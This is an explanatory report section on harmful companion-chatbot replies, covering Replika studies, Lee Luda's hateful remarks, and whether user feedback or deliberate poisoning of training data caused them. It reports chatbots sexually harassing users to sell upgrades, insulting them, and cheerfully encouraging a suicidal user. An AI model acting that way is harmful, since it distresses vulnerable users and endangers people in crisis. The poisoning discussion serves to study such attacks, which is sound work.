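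Users commonly described the chatbot as creepy or disgusting, and a few reported more serious effects. One had panic attacks and sleepless nights after the chatbot threatened to chase them. Another, who had anxiety and wanted somewhere to vent, said the app had traumatised them and that they were crying as they wrote. In 24 reviews, people said sexual messages had undermined the support they were looking for.

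These accounts show that a chatbot's messages can distress people even though no human means them. But the accounts come from short, anonymous reviews, so the researchers could not check anyone's symptoms or find out how long they lasted. The reviews included gender, age or background only when reviewers mentioned it, so they cannot show which groups suffered most.

### Abuse in shared conversations

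*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted to a Replika forum on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, mostly as screenshots. Two researchers classified 2,000 of the excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o classified the rest. The study identified harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29.3% of all the excerpts.

This broad category includes false information and claims to have spied on the user. The table lists the behaviours closest to toxicity as defined here. The last column is calculated from the study's counts.

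| Replika's behaviour | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Disregard for the user's feelings | 1,358 | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| Simulating or encouraging physical violence | 825 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Biased opinions | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Encouraging or trivialising self-harm | 304 | 2.9% | 0.9% |

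Even the last column is not a response toxicity rate. People post conversations they found funny, touching or shocking, so the excerpts probably contain far more abuse than ordinary chats. GPT-4o may also have overcounted. The researchers found harm in only 22.7% of a random sample of 2,000 excerpts. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts, rather than the more than 10,000 that GPT-4o counted.

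Some users had also set out to provoke Replika. In one popular game, they gave it an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. Zhang and colleagues distinguish harm that the chatbot started from harm that the user started, but they do not report how often each occurred, so their figures cannot show how many toxic replies followed a clean query.

Individual excerpts show that some users reacted angrily to Replika's replies. When one user asked what Replika had learned about them, it replied that they were a failure, and the user swore back. When another mentioned that their daughter had been bullied, it replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. That reply angered the user, although it contained no offensive word that a simple filter could catch.

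Replies to people in crisis may be the most dangerous. In one excerpt, a user said they planned to die the next day, and Replika cheerfully encouraged them. The study does not establish what happened to this person. It also mentions a man who died by suicide in 2023 after a chatbot on another app, Chai, encouraged him to. Such a case shows why researchers worry about people who turn to chatbots for support, but one death cannot show how much a chatbot's replies add to the risk of suicide.

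### Whether users taught Replika to harass people

Some people who received these messages suspected that other users had caused them. One reviewer wrote that if the chatbot learned from its conversations, people had turned it into "a big pervert". On the Reddit forum, others guessed that "toxic users" were training toxic bots.

Users' messages could plausibly have caused the harassment, because Weeks and colleagues list Replika among the chatbots that train on conversations with users. Luka's chief executive also said that by August 2021 the app ran on a version of GPT-2 that the company had fine-tuned using user feedback. But neither study had access to Luka's training data, and neither shows that users' messages were the cause, let alone that anyone planted them on purpose.

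The company's decisions could explain much of it. In 93 of the 800 complaints, users described a sales tactic in which the chatbot started a sexual conversation or sent a blurred picture, then asked them to pay for more. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, and peaked in December, when male avatars began sending erotic ones. Complaints fell after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023. The restrictions followed hostile press coverage and an order by Italy's data protection authority, so publicity may also have affected how many people complained.

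Ordinary users could have made the problem worse without meaning to harm anyone. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, who are more likely than others to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If many of them rated sexual replies favorably, training on those ratings could have made such replies more common for everyone, including people who wanted a friend. Only Luka could test this, by comparing versions trained with and without the ratings.

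### Lee Luda's borrowed sentences

A regulator's findings make it clearer where the hateful remarks of Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot, came from. The start-up Scatter Lab released Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the personality of a 20-year-old student. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reports that it attracted more than 750,000 users in the 20 days before the company suspended it.

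By then Luda had told a user that it "really hates" lesbians. Buaeri adds in *AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* that Luda called Black people creepy-looking and told someone who asked about being disabled that disabled people had no choice but to die. Users had also abused Luda, and some men had manipulated it into sexual conversations.

The findings of South Korea's privacy regulator, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises, suggest that Luda's offensive remarks had a cause other than corruption by its users. Some press coverage had implied that users were responsible. The AI Incident Database's *Korean Chatbot Luda Made Offensive Remarks towards Minority Groups* quotes a press description of Luda as "taught hate speech", and Yonhap compared the case with Tay.

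Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages collected from 600,000 people through two of its other apps. It also gave Luda a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and programmed it to reply with messages from that database. The hateful replies were therefore probably sentences that real people had typed in private chats, and no attacker had to plant them.

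Meta's researchers could check the fixed list of replies in their fantasy game, but nobody can read 100 million messages, so Scatter Lab relied on a list of banned words. In *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, explains that it drew up the list during a six-month trial with about 2,000 people. About 820,000 people eventually talked to Luda, and the list proved insufficient. A list of banned words also works poorly for a reply like "disgusting", which is hateful only in some contexts.

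Users could still have influenced which sentence Luda chose, for example by goading it in earlier messages. They are less likely to have changed the model itself. On 8 January, days before the suspension, Kim wrote that Scatter Lab was preparing to train Luda to have better conversations and expected the first results within the quarter.

A screenshot of a hateful reply could look the same whether the words came from the original training data, from goading or from poisoned conversations. It could also be fake. Kim claimed that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or partly obscured, though he seems to have meant only the ones that appeared to leak personal data.

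A good test would have been to search Luda's database for the exact words and, if they were there, find out who wrote them and when. But Scatter Lab later said it had erased the databases and conversations it used to develop Luda, so this may no longer be possible. The public knows as much as it does only because the regulator was investigating a different problem, the company's use of private messages.

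### Who received compensation, and who lost a companion

In April 2021 the regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law, none of which concerned what Luda had said about minorities. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded damages to people whose chats the company had used without proper consent, but neither decision compensated the people Luda had insulted. Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the court's awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won per person and that Scatter Lab had appealed.

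The suspension hurt some users too. According to Kim, many wrote to the company afterwards, including one who said that Luda had wished them a happy birthday when their own parents had not. Kim was planning to bring Luda back and so had a reason to share such letters. But Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people were distressed when a companion app changed or shut down.

An operator that discovers an attack therefore risks hurting some users by keeping the chatbot running and others by withdrawing it. Restoring an older, clean version could reduce both risks if the operator has kept one. Scatter Lab could not easily have done this, because the original Luda was itself the problem. The company launched a new version in October 2022, with a system that detects and penalises abusive users.

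### Effects on mood and opinion

Both Replika studies rely on complaints that people chose to post, so neither can measure the average effect of a toxic reply. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that randomly assigns replies to participants.

Opinions are easier to test this way than distress. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) that people's views can shift when they write with a slanted model. This makes slanted answers, like those of the poisoned Alpaca about Joe Biden, a more realistic concern, because a model can influence its readers without being rude to them. But the finding is about changes of opinion during assisted writing, so it may not apply to conversation or to the distress that insults cause.

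To test the effect of hostile replies, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a polite chatbot or one that occasionally insults them, then compare their moods the same day and a week later. The later measurement matters because lasting distress, such as the sleepless nights one Replika user described, is much more serious than brief annoyance. The study would need informed consent and would have to exclude people at risk, so researchers could learn little from it about the people they worry about most, those who rely on a chatbot when they are lonely or in crisis.

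Companies could learn something about these users from changes they have already made. Replika's female avatars could send erotic selfies about three months before its male avatars could. Luka could compare complaints from users with female avatars and users with male avatars over those months. Publicity would be less likely to distort the result, since both groups were exposed to the same news. The groups might still differ in other ways, such as how many users already wanted a romantic partner.

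### Whether anyone has traced harm to an injection attack

The public evidence on Replika, Luda and Grok does not show that deliberate injection into their training data harmed users. Even Tay is a doubtful example, because nobody has shown that the trolls changed its weights.

Tracing harm to an attack would require the operator to find the planted messages in the chatbot's training data and link them to hostile accounts. The operator would then have to show that a version trained without those messages did not give the same abusive replies. Someone would also have to gather evidence from the victims of how the replies affected them.

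Outsiders can collect users' descriptions of their experiences, as both Replika studies did, but the operator holds the rest of the evidence. A company has a motive to blame attackers for its own fault, so its explanation should not be accepted on its word alone. An operator that deletes a faulty chatbot's data to protect people's privacy, as Scatter Lab says it did, may also destroy the only means of finding out what went wrong.
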